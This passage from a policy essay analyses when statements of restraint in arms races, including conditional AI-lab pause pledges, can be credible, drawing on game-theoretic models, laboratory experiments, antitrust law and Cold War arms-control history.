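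The mechanism works only if the risk of a hostile response is neither too small nor too large. If it is too small, every speaker makes threats and the rival ignores them. If it is too large, a speaker determined to fight may keep quiet to catch its rival unprepared. A rival that suspects this has less reason to trust a peaceful tone.

Trager's argument gives more support to a statement such as "we will build this weapon if you do" than to "we do not intend to build it". A false threat may bring on a conflict that the speaker did not want, but a false promise of restraint usually brings a racer only benefits, because the rival relaxes. The Baliga and Sjöström model supports the same conclusion, since a government that says Hawk reveals much more about itself than one that says Dove.

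### When one side cannot keep up

Limits on money or technology can also prevent useful talk. In *Pre-play Communication in Games of Two-Sided Incomplete Information*, Fey, Kim and Rothenberg (2007) let each side choose how much to arm, rather than only whether to arm. Suppose each side has a basic need for arms between 0 and 1, known only to itself, and wants that amount plus half of what its rival has. If both basic needs are 1, both sides end up with 2.

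If both sides can afford an arms level of 2, they can tell each other the truth about their needs. Each can adjust exactly to whatever the other does, so neither gains by misleading the other. But a side with fewer resources may be unable to match a heavily armed rival, so it would like to understate its need to make the rival build less, and the rival knows this. If neither side can afford more than about 1.67, talk conveys no information. If only one side is short of resources, some informative communication may still be possible, but it leaves the poorer side worse off. In the most informative equilibrium with a moderate shortage, the poorer side reveals its need exactly, while the richer side sends the same message whether its need is high or very high.

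Honesty in this model is fragile even without limits, because a side that can match anything does equally well by lying or telling the truth. Still, the result goes against the natural assumption that states with small budgets are the easiest to talk into restraint.

### What players do in the laboratory

Experiments can test whether people behave as these models predict. In *Communication in coordination games* (1992), Cooper and colleagues included a version of the stag hunt in which each player earned 1,000 points if both cooperated, a player who cooperated alone earned nothing, and a player who made the safe choice earned 800 whatever the other did. The subjects played 22 rounds. In the last 11, according to Charness, both players cooperated 0 percent of the time without messages, 53 percent when one player could send a message, and 90 percent when both could. Two-way messages may work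 better because each player then hears about the other's intentions.

As in Skyrms's stag hunt, a player who makes the safe choice has no reason to lie, so this game does not test Aumann's argument. Clark and colleagues changed the payoffs so that the safe choice paid 900 if the other player cooperated and 700 otherwise. With two-way messages, players announced cooperation 81 percent of the time but chose it only 42 percent of the time, which was still more than the 19 percent without messages. Even when both players announced cooperation, they went through with it only half the time, compared with 96 percent when Clark's team repeated the earlier game.

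Charness's own results were far more favourable to talk. He recruited 252 people, nearly all of them students, who earned an average of about $10 and met randomly chosen partners over ten rounds. In the stag hunt games, each player earned 90 pesetas if both cooperated. Playing safe paid 80 if the other player cooperated and 70 if not, while cooperating alone paid 50, 10 or 0 depending on the version. In the main treatment, one player sent a written note before both made their decisions, as in Charness's prisoner's dilemma. Both players cooperated 86 percent of the time with the notes, compared with between 13 and 21 percent without them. With notes, making it riskier to cooperate alone had no noticeable effect.

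When the sender had to choose an action before writing the message, the results were much closer to those without messages, as Farrell had suggested they might be. The same kind of message had almost no effect in the prisoner's dilemma, so the students were not simply keeping their word out of habit.

Players in Charness's riskiest version needed the same confidence to make cooperating worthwhile as those in Clark's game, a 7/8 chance that the other would cooperate. But Clark's players had more reason to lie. The other player's cooperation earned someone playing safe an extra 200 points, a fifth of the top payoff, compared with 10 pesetas out of 90 in Charness's game. The experiments also used different message systems, so the payoffs may not explain the whole gap in results. Clark's game is the closer comparison for an arms race because its players had more reason to lie.

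Khan tested the Baliga and Sjöström model itself, with 160 subjects at the University of Birmingham. Each played once, against a stranger, and knew only his or her own cost of arming. The instructions called the choices X and Y and did not mention weapons. On average, 10 percent of players were committed racers, 40 percent had a medium cost and 50 percent had a high one. Khan set the high cost so that the multiplier condition held in half the sessions, and set it slightly higher in the other half so that the condition failed. In half the sessions of each kind, pairs could exchange free-form messages before choosing.

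| | Raced without messages | Raced with messages |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplier condition fails | 22 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
| Multiplier condition holds | 26 of 40 | 3 of 40 |

Messages cut the share of players who raced from more than half to 7.5 percent. The multiplier condition made no significant difference, and Khan suggests that subjects may not follow the long chain of beliefs about beliefs that it requires. The payoffs also made the experiment a weak test of the condition. Even where it held, a high-cost player who expected other high-cost players to restrain was indifferent between the two choices, so it would take little fear to make that player race.

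The players also did better than the model predicts. If the middling 40 percent had all said Hawk and everyone had then acted as in the model, more than half of the players would have raced. Talk probably worked in a simpler way in this experiment than the theory describes, with most players proposing restraint and believing each other.

### From students to states

These experiments are strong evidence against the claim that a self-serving promise can never change what a listener does. They are much weaker evidence of how often such a promise would work between governments. A student who trusts the wrong person in a round of Charness's game loses less than a dollar, while a government may lose a war. The models represent this difference as a larger loss from misplaced trust. Charness's results barely changed when he increased that loss, but he could vary it only within a range of 50 pesetas,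 or about 33 cents.

The students also knew more than governments do. Charness's subjects could see each other's payoffs, and Khan's knew exactly how common committed racers were. A government has to guess both, and its guess may be what is in dispute. Khan's review of earlier experiments mentions the complaint that laboratory games leave out most of the real context of a conflict, and McBride and Skaperdas's view that playing a game repeatedly does not capture how conflicts between countries develop over time. The students also decided for themselves, but a country, as Baliga and Sjöström point out, contains groups with very different preferences, some of which may want negotiations to fail.

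Most of these games had only two players at a time. Charness cites experiments by Van Huyck and colleagues in which players exchanged no messages. Small fixed groups learned to coordinate on the best outcome, but large groups did not. One nervous member can make caution the sensible choice for everyone else, and each additional state or company in a race makes it more likely that at least one will be nervous.

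## The view that a statement must carry a cost or a condition

A rival may learn something from a promise if the leader loses something by making or breaking it, even if the rival learns nothing from promises that involve no such loss. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways for a leader to take on such a loss. Leaders sink costs when they spend something they will not get back whatever happens next, as when a government pays to mobilise its troops. They tie their hands when they ensure that breaking their word will hurt them later, usually because an audience at home will punish them.

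### Paying now or paying later

The stag hunt table gives a simple example of a sunk cost. A speaker that has already decided to race gains only 1 if the rival believes its promise of restraint. A speaker that wants joint restraint gains 2, because it gets 4 if the rival believes the promise and otherwise races as well and gets 2. Now suppose a government abandons a half-built weapons plant when it makes the promise, losing 1.5. Only a sincere government comes out ahead by doing this, so the rival has good reason to believe the promise.

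An insincere speaker will not imitate a signal that costs more than the speaker would gain from being believed. The signal is useful only if its cost is also less than a sincere speaker would gain. Sometimes no cost meets both conditions. If an insincere speaker would get 5 by racing alone, as in the prisoner's dilemma, being believed is worth 3 to it. Deterring it would then require a cost above 3, which is more than a sincere speaker would gain.

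Tying hands can still work in that case. If the speaker faces a penalty of 1.5 for racing after it has promised not to, breaking the promise to a trusting rival yields 3.5 and keeping it yields 4, so even a speaker that would have liked to race keeps its word. A sincere speaker never incurs the penalty. The rival doesn't need to work out which kind of speaker it faces. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, credits Fearon with separating signalling from commitment, which scholars had often muddled. A sunk cost signals what the speaker already wanted to do, whereas a penalty commits the speaker by changing what it will want to do.

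The promise is risky because the rival may race anyway. The speaker then gets 0 if it keeps the promise and 0.5 if it breaks it, when it could have had 2 by promising nothing. A speaker that binds itself therefore has a strong reason to add a condition that releases it if the rival races.

Fearon's own model concerned threats rather than promises of restraint. Leaders in the model never bluff with either kind of signal, meaning that they never make a costly threat and then give way when challenged. They do better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs, because a hand-tying threat that works costs them nothing, whereas sunk costs are lost whether or not the threat works. But tying hands carries a greater risk of war, since a leader who has made it costly to back down may have to fight.

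Fearon found it puzzling that real leaders sometimes bluff. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, points out that mobilising troops costs a government money whatever happens, but also makes it more likely to win a war, which makes fighting more attractive. In Slantchev's model, which includes both effects, bluffing is possible. Steps of restraint often have two effects as well. A government that scraps missiles loses their value at once, and would also have to spend time and money replacing them if it changed its mind.

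### A first step of the right size

A gesture of restraint can also hurt the state that makes it, because the rival may take advantage of it. Offensive realists, who think that states must assume the worst about each other, doubt that such gestures can show a state is peaceful, because a hostile state will also make a small gesture and a peaceful state will not dare to make a large one.

Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, showed that trustworthy sides can reassure each other if they are willing to take bigger risks for joint restraint than untrustworthy sides are. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, set out a version of Kydd's model with simple payoffs. Two sides choose twice whether to restrain or race. Each is either benign or hostile, and knows only its own type. In the second round, both get 0 if both race, and a side that restrains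 alone gets −1. A benign side gets 2 from joint restraint and 1 from racing alone, while a hostile side gets 1 from joint restraint and 2 from racing alone. The first round has the same payoffs multiplied by some factor, so it can be a small trial or a serious gamble.

Suppose each side sees only a one in five chance that the other is benign. In a single round, even a benign side would race. The table shows what a side can expect over two rounds if the other side shows restraint in the first round only when it is benign, and both sides judge intentions accordingly.

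| First-round stakes (second round = 1) | Benign side restrains first | Benign side races first | Hostile side restrains first | Hostile side races first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.04 | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.20 | −0.20 | 0.40 |

When the stakes are 0.2, a hostile side does better by showing restraint to appear benign, because it gives up little now and can exploit the other side's trust later. Restraint is therefore not evidence that a side is benign. When the stakes are 1, a benign side will not risk restraint. At 0.5, the benign side shows restraint and the hostile side races, so two benign sides can recognise each other and both show restraint in the second round.

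According to Yoder and Haynes, Kydd later concluded that benign states can always find a suitable first step, however little they trust each other. That is true with these payoffs, but the range of suitable stakes narrows quickly as trust falls. If *t*, the chance that the other side is benign, is below one half, the stakes must lie between 2*t* and 2*t*/(1 − 2*t*). When *t* is one in three, the range is 0.67 to 2. At one in ten it is 0.2 to 0.25, and at one in a hundred it is 0.02 to 0.0204. Governments that deeply distrust each other would have to choose the size of their first step very precisely, which would require knowing a good deal about each other's payoffs.

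Yoder and Haynes tested the model on 321 people, nearly all of them undergraduates, who could earn up to $1 in the second round of each game. The mechanism worked in the direction Kydd predicted. Benign players sent less than 60 percent of the cooperative signals when the first-round stakes were lowest, and nearly 85 percent when they were highest. Pairs of benign players cooperated most often in the second round when the first-round stakes were intermediate. But they cooperated much less often than the model predicts. When players knew that only one in three was benign, benign pairs failed to cooperate 60 to 80 percent of the time, even at intermediate stakes. Initial distrust made reassurance harder, although in Kydd's theory it should only have changed the best size for the first step.

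A government that follows Kydd's reasoning would announce a limited step that the rival can see, such as closing one of several test ranges, rather than promise to give up testing. The step would have to be big enough that a government bent on testing would rather keep the range open. This works only if hostile governments want what they can gain today. If they expect to gain far more later, they may be willing to give up almost anything now to get it.

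### Promising not to use a decisive advantage

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, imagine that the United States is on course to develop AI that outperforms people at most or all mental work, well before anyone else. Its adversaries might fear a decisive strategic advantage, which would let the United States get its way in every contest of power and keep that position indefinitely. Patell and Guest think such an advantage may not be technically possible, but an adversary that feared it might start a war to prevent it. The United States could therefore try to show that it would not "trample" other countries, meaning use the advantage to threaten their survival. By restraint, Patell and Guest mean not abusing the technology, rather than not building it.

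Their model reverses Fearon's, so that the speaker tries to prove that it would not attack rather than that it would fight. The United States is either restrained or aggressive, and the rival does not know which. The United States sends a signal, and the rival then decides whether to start a preventive war. If there is no war, the United States gains its advantage and decides whether to use it against the rival.

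Patell and Guest use letters for the payoffs, and the numbers here are one example that fits their conditions. In a preventive war, each side gets −10. If the United States tramples the rival, the rival gets −100, an aggressive United States gets 50, and a restrained one gets 0. If neither happens, both sides get 0. The rival therefore starts a war if it sees more than a 10 percent chance that the United States would trample it. Patell and Guest analyze four kinds of costly signal, following a classification by the political scientist Kai Quek.

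| Kind of cost | When the United States pays | Whether it can avoid the cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Now | No | No price distinguishes a restrained government from an aggressive one |
| Instalment | Later | No | The same |
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, by not trampling | Even an aggressive government holds back if the penalty is at least 50 |
| Reducible | Now | It gets its payment back if it does not trample | Even an aggressive government holds back if the payment is at least 50 |

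Sunk costs fail as a signal of restraint because an aggressive government has more to gain from peace than a restrained one. If it keeps the rival from attacking, it avoids a loss of 10 and later gains 50, so it would accept a cost of up to 60 to send a convincing signal. A restrained government only avoids the loss of 10, so it would accept a cost of at most 10. Instalment costs, such as the upkeep of a military base abroad, fail for the same reason. The government bears them whether or not it tramples anyone, so they do not make trampling less attractive.

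A penalty makes breaking the promise less attractive. If the penalty is 50 or more, both kinds of government make the promise and keep it. The rival then can't learn from the promise which kind of government it faces, but it no longer needs to know, because both behave the same way. Patell and Guest find one case in which a promise does reveal the difference. An aggressive government might dread leaving its advantage unused, because the rival could catch up. If leaving it unused is as bad for that government as a war, and the penalty is at least 60, it would rather have the war at once than make the promise.

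Reducible costs work like a deposit. In Quek's example, a government builds bomb shelters, which cost money now but reduce its losses if it later goes to war. Shelters signal a willingness to fight, so Patell and Guest reverse the idea and have the government recover its money by staying peaceful. A deposit has an advantage over a public promise because it doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to punish the speaker.

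In practice, the penalty or deposit might need to be enormous, and it could stop deterring a broken promise just when the rival needed it to. Other countries can punish a state only while that state still needs them, and Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary if the country gained from it. A deposit that looks huge today might be trivial to an economy transformed by AI.

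Governments also change. If there is more than a 10 percent chance that a restrained government will become aggressive before it gains its advantage, the rival in the example attacks even though it believes the present government is sincere. A penalty of 50 would still deter the aggressive successor, unless it came to value domination more. Changes of government therefore do less damage to tying hands than to signals that only reveal what the present leaders are like, although Patell and Guest present them as a problem for both.

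The measures that Patell and Guest propose for the near future mostly fall under tying hands. The United States could publicly vow to respect other countries' sovereignty and make the vow harder to break. It could write the principle into the documents that define how its AI systems should behave, with a public procedure for changing them. Congress could claim a larger role in decisions to use force, so that a president who broke the vow would also have to defy Congress. The wording of such a law would matter, because one earlier bill defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation lasting more than a week, and a strike with AI-designed weapons might be over much sooner.

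Paying researchers to make AI systems obey such principles would be partly a sunk cost and partly an instalment cost. It would be a weak signal because developers want obedient systems anyway.

The United States could incur a reducible cost by keeping many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and using them remotely. The host would seize or destroy the chips if the United States abused its power against anyone. Because the chips would stay there indefinitely, an aggressive government could not wait to get them back before it attacked. It might try to take them by force, but it would have to do so at the same moment as it struck its adversary.

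Patell and Guest also discuss removing the option of attack altogether, for example with weapons that can fire only in response to aggression. Rivals would have to verify that these weapons worked as described and that the United States had no others.

Patell and Guest admit that politicians are very unlikely to accept the stronger measures today, but they conclude, more hopefully, that a rival may not need much reassurance. In their example, a rival sees a 50 percent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50 percent chance that the United States would get one, and a 60 percent chance that the United States would then trample its rivals. Multiplying these gives a 15 percent danger, which is enough for the rival to go to war. If new oversight and public commitments lowered the last figure to 35 percent, the danger would fall to about 9 percent and the rival would wait, although it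 would still distrust the United States a good deal.

### Promises that depend on what others do

Few AI companies have offered deposits or penalties. When they speak about slowing down, they usually attach a condition instead. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) describes an unconditional appeal from 2023, in which the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, asked all labs to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed, but no lab paused. Felstead's explanation is that none could be confident that the others would follow.

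A conditional pledge can remove the fear of showing restraint while the other side races. In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose each side promises to show restraint for as long as inspectors find the other doing the same. If the inspectors catch any breach at once, either both sides show restraint and get 4 each, or both race and get 2 each. Neither side can get 5 by cheating and leave the other with 0.

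Real inspectors would take time to catch a cheat. If they need a tenth of the period, the cheat gets 5 for that tenth and 2 afterwards, an average of 2.3. The deceived side averages 1.8, only slightly worse than if both had raced from the start. Each side then does better by complying if it sees more than about an 11 percent chance that the other will comply, whereas in the original game no amount of trust was enough. The calculation fails if a side can gain an insurmountable lead in a tenth of the period. Critics fear that a lab could do this with a hidden training run.

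A pledge to stop if others stop reveals much less about the speaker's intentions when the condition is unlikely to be met. Suppose a company intends to race. It gains 1 unit of goodwill by making the pledge, but would lose 20 units if the others stopped and it had to stop too. If it sees a 1 percent chance that the others will stop, its expected loss is 0.2 units, so it benefits from making the pledge. At 30 percent the expected loss is 6 units, so it would rather say nothing. When everyone expects the condition to fail, sincere and insincere companies both have reason to make the pledge, so a rival learns almost nothing about which kind it faces.

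Hassabis's "I think so" at Davos came close to this extreme, since the question assumed that every other big AI company was already willing to pause. Campaigners for AI safety applauded his reply. But in *Which AI Titan should you root for?*, Robert Wright of the Nonzero newsletter called it "a pretty easy thing to say", because nobody expected all the other companies to agree any time soon. Hassabis's own remarks also suggested that such agreement was unlikely soon. According to *Hassabis on the future of AI*, he went on to say that a pause by one company, one country or even the whole West would be "no use unless the whole world agrees", at least on minimum standards, and that international cooperation was "a little bit tricky at the moment".

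Anthropic went further in June 2026 by describing what it would do itself. The company wrote that it expected to "slow down or temporarily pause" if its competitors near the frontier verifiably did the same. Systems for checking this would have to exist first. The statement is only a forecast, and it doesn't specify which developers count as near the frontier.

Readers disagreed about how much this pledge meant. Felstead took it to mean that a market leader was prepared to halt its most lucrative work if its competitors did the same. Fudan University's analysts saw only "a vague willingness to participate". The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, did not think it was a genuine call to slow down. The Fudan analysts also note that Anthropic released two new models five days later. The releases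 did not breach the pledge, because its condition had not been met. They are also weak evidence of insincerity, since a company that wanted a joint pause but would not stop alone could have done the same.

Anthropic itself gave reason to think the condition would be hard to meet when it wrote that arms control inspections took decades to set up and that AI does not allow that much time. Anthropic therefore risked little by making the pledge. In the same document, it also committed its research institute to helping build the systems needed for verification. This work costs money and, if it succeeds, makes the condition more likely to be met. A company that privately hoped never to pause would have little reason to put much effort into it, so the size of that effort is better evidence of Anthropic's willingness to pause than the pledge is.

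A speaker can make its pledge more informative by naming fewer companies, relying on checks that already exist, or setting a date, because each of these raises the chance that it will have to act. Better verification would also make existing pledges more informative, because the companies that made them would then have to stop or explain publicly why they would not. A company's refusal to make even a pledge it is unlikely to have to act on is also informative, and may mean that it would not stop under any conditions.

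### A pledge by the people who do the work

Employees can make conditional pledges too, and keeping them would require a more personal sacrifice. One proposal would invite researchers at seven American and Chinese labs to pledge that they will stop advancing AI capabilities for a set number of months once enough of their peers have made the same pledge. They could take leave, walk out, or come to work but do only safety research. A website would publish the number of signatures from each lab without naming the lab. The proposal is still a sketch. It doesn't specify how long the stoppage would last, and it would begin with a survey of what researchers would accept.

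Nobody who signed would have to stop work alone, so the first people to sign would risk very little. The risk would grow as the total approached the trigger. If the trigger were 1,000 signatures, the 990th person to sign could expect to be off work within weeks. That person might lose their job, and some foreign staff in the United States would then have 60 days to find another employer to sponsor their visas. Researchers at Chinese labs might also attract the attention of the state. A total of 990 would therefore be much stronger evidence of concern than a total of 10, both because more people had signed and because the later signers had accepted more risk.

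Anonymity would protect the signers from their employers, but it would also weaken the pledge. The public could not tell who had signed and then stayed at work, so no one could punish them for it. Rival companies could not tell which labs were about to lose their staff.

A long stoppage would also need signatures from the labs a few months behind the leaders, which could otherwise overtake them. And researchers may be losing their leverage. Anthropic says that by May 2026 its AI was writing more than 80 percent of the code the company merged, although people still made most of the decisions about what to work on.

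### When the agreement itself may be illegal

Companies that wanted to bind themselves to one another would run into antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements in restraint of trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but they condemn a few kinds, such as agreements to limit output, without hearing any justification. A joint pause is, in form, an agreement to stop developing and releasing products.

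Felstead uses a scheme that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed to show how the risk depends on the design. Under it, labs would test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause work on it and notify the other labs, which would pause work on similar models until someone found a way to make them safe.

If each lab decides for itself whether to pause, the labs have no agreement and face little legal risk. If they sign a contract to pause together, a court may condemn it outright. Each lab could instead sign a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and orders the pauses. Felstead thinks this is easier to defend, but one lab's failed test would still hold back another lab's products.

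The features that would make a pledge believable therefore carry the most legal risk. Commitments, duties to notify, inspections and penalties for cheating would help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed. A court might also see matching public pledges as an agreement if each takes effect when the others do.

Safety may not be an adequate defence in an antitrust case. An association of engineers once argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous work, and the Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead allows that judges might be more lenient about catastrophic risks from AI. But the prospect of years of litigation and triple damages could deter a company even if it would eventually have won.

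American regulators could lower the antitrust risk by issuing guidance on which kinds of safety cooperation they would accept, and in 2026 they opened an inquiry into collaboration between competitors. Congress could remove most of the risk by requiring labs to stop at defined danger thresholds, since companies that obey a statute are not conspiring. Felstead thinks legislation is the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term. Until the law changes, an insincere company can pledge to pause with the others and then blame antitrust law when nothing happens. A company that wanted the pause would have reason to spend money and political capital to change the law.

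## The view that statements prepare later agreements

A call for restraint that changes nothing this year may still help bring about an agreement in ten years. The calculation of a statement's value counts this possibility under gains in later rounds, and a speaker whose rival refuses to change course may have little else to hope for. The speaker might follow its words with small steps until the rival begins to trust it. Its arguments might reach people inside the rival's government who already want restraint, and help them win. Or so many other states might take up the proposal that refusing it harms the rival.

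### Osgood's small steps

The psychologist Charles Osgood thought that the Cold War rivals were caught in a spiral, each answering the other's threats with new ones. In 1962 he proposed reversing the spiral through what he called graduated reciprocation in tension reduction, or GRIT. One government announces a small conciliatory step, explains that it is part of a policy of reducing tension, and invites the rival to respond however it likes. It takes the step whether or not the rival has responded, then announces another. Osgood's rules, which Clinton St. Quarterly (1987) quotes, also call for variety, so a scientific exchange might follow a troop withdrawal. The government has to continue for a considerable time, even if relations worsen elsewhere, but it takes bigger risks only as the rival reciprocates.

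A rival can dismiss one gesture as a trick more easily than a long series of them. Suppose the rival sees a 30 percent chance that the speaker is sincere and, as in the stag hunt table, needs to be two-thirds sure before it restrains itself. It thinks a sincere government would carry out each unrewarded step nine times in ten, and an insincere one six times in ten. The first completed step raises its estimate to 39 percent, the second to 49 and the third to 59. The rival keeps racing after each of these steps, so all three look like failures. The fourth raises the estimate to 68 percent, and the rival restrains itself.

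If the rival thinks an insincere government would take the same steps just as readily, it will not change its estimate. Something like this happened to the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev, who cut the Soviet armed forces by more than two million men between 1953 and 1961. The Eisenhower administration replied that economic conditions had forced the cuts on him and that they hardly mattered in an age of nuclear weapons. Bunn and Holloway (1998) point out in *Arms Control without Treaties?* that Khrushchev was also telling the West that communism would bury capitalism, which did nothing to change his country's image as an enemy.

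Bunn and Holloway compare Osgood's method with two other ways of starting without a treaty. In tit-for-tat, a government takes one cooperative step and then copies whatever its rival does. In a conditional offer, the government states in advance what the rival must do in return.

| | Osgood's method | Tit-for-tat | Conditional offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example of a first move | Remove 50 warheads, say that more will follow and invite a response | Remove 50 warheads and announce it | Offer to remove 100 warheads if the rival does the same |
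| If the rival does nothing | Take further steps | Wait | Pull back |
| If the rival takes advantage | Probably retaliate | Retaliate | Pull back or retaliate |
| Who chooses the rival's response | The rival | The rival | The speaker |

Bunn and Holloway cite statistical studies that found Osgood's method much more effective than tit-for-tat, but in their own review of Cold War cases, conditional offers did best. A single friendly step with no request attached seems to have been too little to overcome inertia in the rival's bureaucracy.

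Even the usual example of GRIT, Osgood's method, was partly a conditional offer. In June 1963 President Kennedy gave a speech calling for a relaxation of tensions and announced that the United States would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, so long as the Soviet Union did not test there. Soviet testing paused, Khrushchev accepted in principle a ban on all but underground tests, and the two sides soon negotiated a treaty. But they had been discussing a test ban since 1958, and the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both only months before. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, said much later that he had only recently heard of GRIT.

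The thaw had begun to stall by autumn. Amitai Etzioni, a sociologist quoted in Clinton St. Quarterly, thought the Soviet Union had responded too well. It began to offer its own initiatives, and Washington had to match them or spoil the mood, while West Germany objected and an election approached.

### Allies inside the rival's government

A statement that fails to persuade a rival's leaders can still affect what they are able to agree to later. *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam 1988) describes international negotiation as a game on two boards. A leader bargains with foreign governments on one board and, on the other, with legislators, ministries and interest groups at home, who can block whatever the leader brings back. A country's win-set, in Putnam's terms, is the set of agreements that these domestic groups would accept. Two governments can conclude an agreement only if their win-sets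 overlap.

Suppose the speaker's legislature would accept any equal limit between 600 and 900 missiles, and the rival's would accept any limit between 1,000 and 1,400. The speaker proposes 875, and the rival rejects it. Over the next few years, the speaker's arguments persuade some of the rival's legislators that a large arsenal is a waste of money, and the rival's legislature becomes willing to accept a limit as low as 850. Both legislatures would now accept the original proposal of 875.

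Putnam's main example is the 1978 economic summit in Bonn, where West Germany and Japan promised to stimulate their economies and the United States promised to free its oil prices. In each country, a faction already wanted the policy that foreigners were demanding, but it was outnumbered until the foreign pressure came. An official at Japan's finance ministry, which had opposed the stimulus, attributed the outcome to "Seventy percent foreign pressure, 30 percent internal politics". Putnam calls this effect of foreign pressure reverberation. He thinks it is probably more common in economic than in military negotiations, and that pressure is more likely to cause a backlash when it comes from an adversary. By this reasoning, reverberation is least likely when a call for restraint is addressed to a military rival.

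This has happened even between military rivals. In 1983 the Soviet leader Yuri Andropov told visiting American senators that his country would not be the first to put anti-satellite weapons into space. Mikhail Gorbachev later continued a halt to Soviet tests of such weapons and asked the United States to stop testing too. The Reagan administration responded with a test of its own in 1985, but Congress was more receptive. According to Bunn and Holloway, it cut off funds in 1986 for testing against objects in space as long as the Soviet Union refrained from such tests, and it kept some version of this restriction until 1995.

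Putnam's theory requires that some members of Congress already disliked the weapon, which makes it hard to say how much the Soviet offer added. At the least, the offer gave those members a condition to write into the law and an answer to colleagues who feared that the United States would be the only side to stop.

### Scientists and missile defence

Arguments can also reach a rival's government through its experts. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union was working on defences against ballistic missiles, and it was not obvious that such defences could be dangerous. In 1964 American scientists argued to Soviet colleagues that a determined attacker could get through any defence, and that building one would only make the other side build more missiles. They proposed a treaty to limit defences. According to Physics Today's *Arms Control Physics*, two senior scientists, Lev Artsimovich and Mikhail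 Millionshchikov, later helped bring the Soviet government round to this position.

The theory behind the proposal was quite new. Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, credits it to an American "epistemic community", a network of experts with shared beliefs about how a problem works. Leaders had no past nuclear war to learn from, so they based their expectations on abstract models that these experts supplied. Schelling and Henry Kissinger attended a seminar on arms control at Harvard and MIT in about 1960. Evangelista (2023), in *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War*, says that experts on the two sides exchanged ideas through channels including the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both blocs discussed disarmament, and a smaller Soviet-American study group.

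Soviet leaders took years to change their position. When President Johnson proposed limits in his secret letter of 1967, they still opposed restricting defences. They agreed to negotiate in 1968. Bunn and Holloway report that by then American satellites showed that work had stopped at a new site near Moscow that was two-thirds complete. The two governments signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty in 1972, eight years after the scientists' conversations.

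The argument came back in 1983, when President Reagan announced a plan for missile defences in space. A group of Soviet scientists wrote an open letter asking whether their American colleagues had changed their minds. According to *Gorbachev's unofficial arms control advisers* in Physics Today, they recalled in the letter that American physicists had helped convince senior Soviet physicists in the late 1960s that such defences were futile and would stimulate an arms race. The Federation of American Scientists replied that it wanted the ABM Treaty strengthened. *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race* (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026), a participants' account, describes how Sagdeev led studies for the Soviet group that advised Moscow to rely on much cheaper countermeasures instead of copying the American plan.

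Some of these scientists were deliberately trying to influence domestic politics, Putnam's second board. In Moscow in April 1985, Jeremy Stone, the federation's director, argued that if both countries began cutting offensive missiles, political support for Reagan's programme would disappear in the United States. By his reasoning, the Soviet Union could weaken support for the programme in Washington through restraint, but not through objections.

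The 1964 conversations, though, were private and took place between people who could check each other's physics. A Soviet physicist who doubted that decoys would defeat a defence could do the calculation, while a general who hears a foreign president call for restraint on television has much less information to judge by. Like Johnson's letter, the conversations are better evidence of what private talks can achieve than of what public statements can, although they suggest that an idea can take years to have an effect.

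### When refusal becomes embarrassing

Public statements matter more when the speaker is trying to establish a norm, a shared standard of how states ought to behave. The political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink describe three stages in a norm's development. At first, a few committed people and governments try to persuade others, usually against an existing view of what is normal. Once enough states have joined, others follow in a cascade, because they want to be seen as respectable members of the group or because existing members praise states that join and shame those that don't. In the final stage, states follow the norm without thinking about it, as armies do when they spare medical staff.

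States that give up a weapon early can change the choices of later ones. Suppose a state that keeps the weapon suffers 1 unit of embarrassment for every ten states that have given it up. A state that values the weapon at 3 units will give it up once thirty others have. Its decision raises the embarrassment to 3.1, enough to move a state that values the weapon at 3.1, and so on up the scale. But with fewer than 200 states, the embarrassment can never reach 20, so a state that values the weapon at 50 will keep it even if every other state gives it up.

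The rival whose decision determines the outcome is often the state that values the weapon most. Finnemore and Sikkink allow for this by considering both how many states adopt a norm and how important those states are. They think a norm cascade rarely starts before about a third of states have adopted the norm, and they call a state critical if the norm cannot achieve its purpose without that state.

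### The pledge not to blow up satellites

In April 2022 the United States became the first country to promise not to carry out destructive tests of direct-ascent anti-satellite missiles, which are fired at a satellite from the ground or the air. Each test scatters debris that can hit anyone's spacecraft. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Commits to ASAT Ban* (2022) counts 16 destructive anti-satellite tests since 1968, which left more than 6,300 pieces of debris. According to Secure World Foundation's *Continuing the Destructive DA-ASAT Missile Test Moratorium*, a Russian test in November 2021 produced more than 1,800 of those pieces and largely prompted the American promise.

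The pledge spread quickly at first. Seven countries had made it by October 2022, as the Arms Control Association's *Seven Countries Join ASAT Test Ban* (2022) reported. That December, the UN General Assembly voted 155 to 9 for resolution 77/41, which called on all states to make the pledge. By October 2023 the total had reached 37, including every member of the European Union, according to Secure World Foundation's *Space Industry Statement in Support of International Commitments to Not Conduct ASAT Tests*, which 54 companies from 17 countries have signed. Only one more country had joined by January 2025, bringing the total to 38, about a fifth of the world's states.

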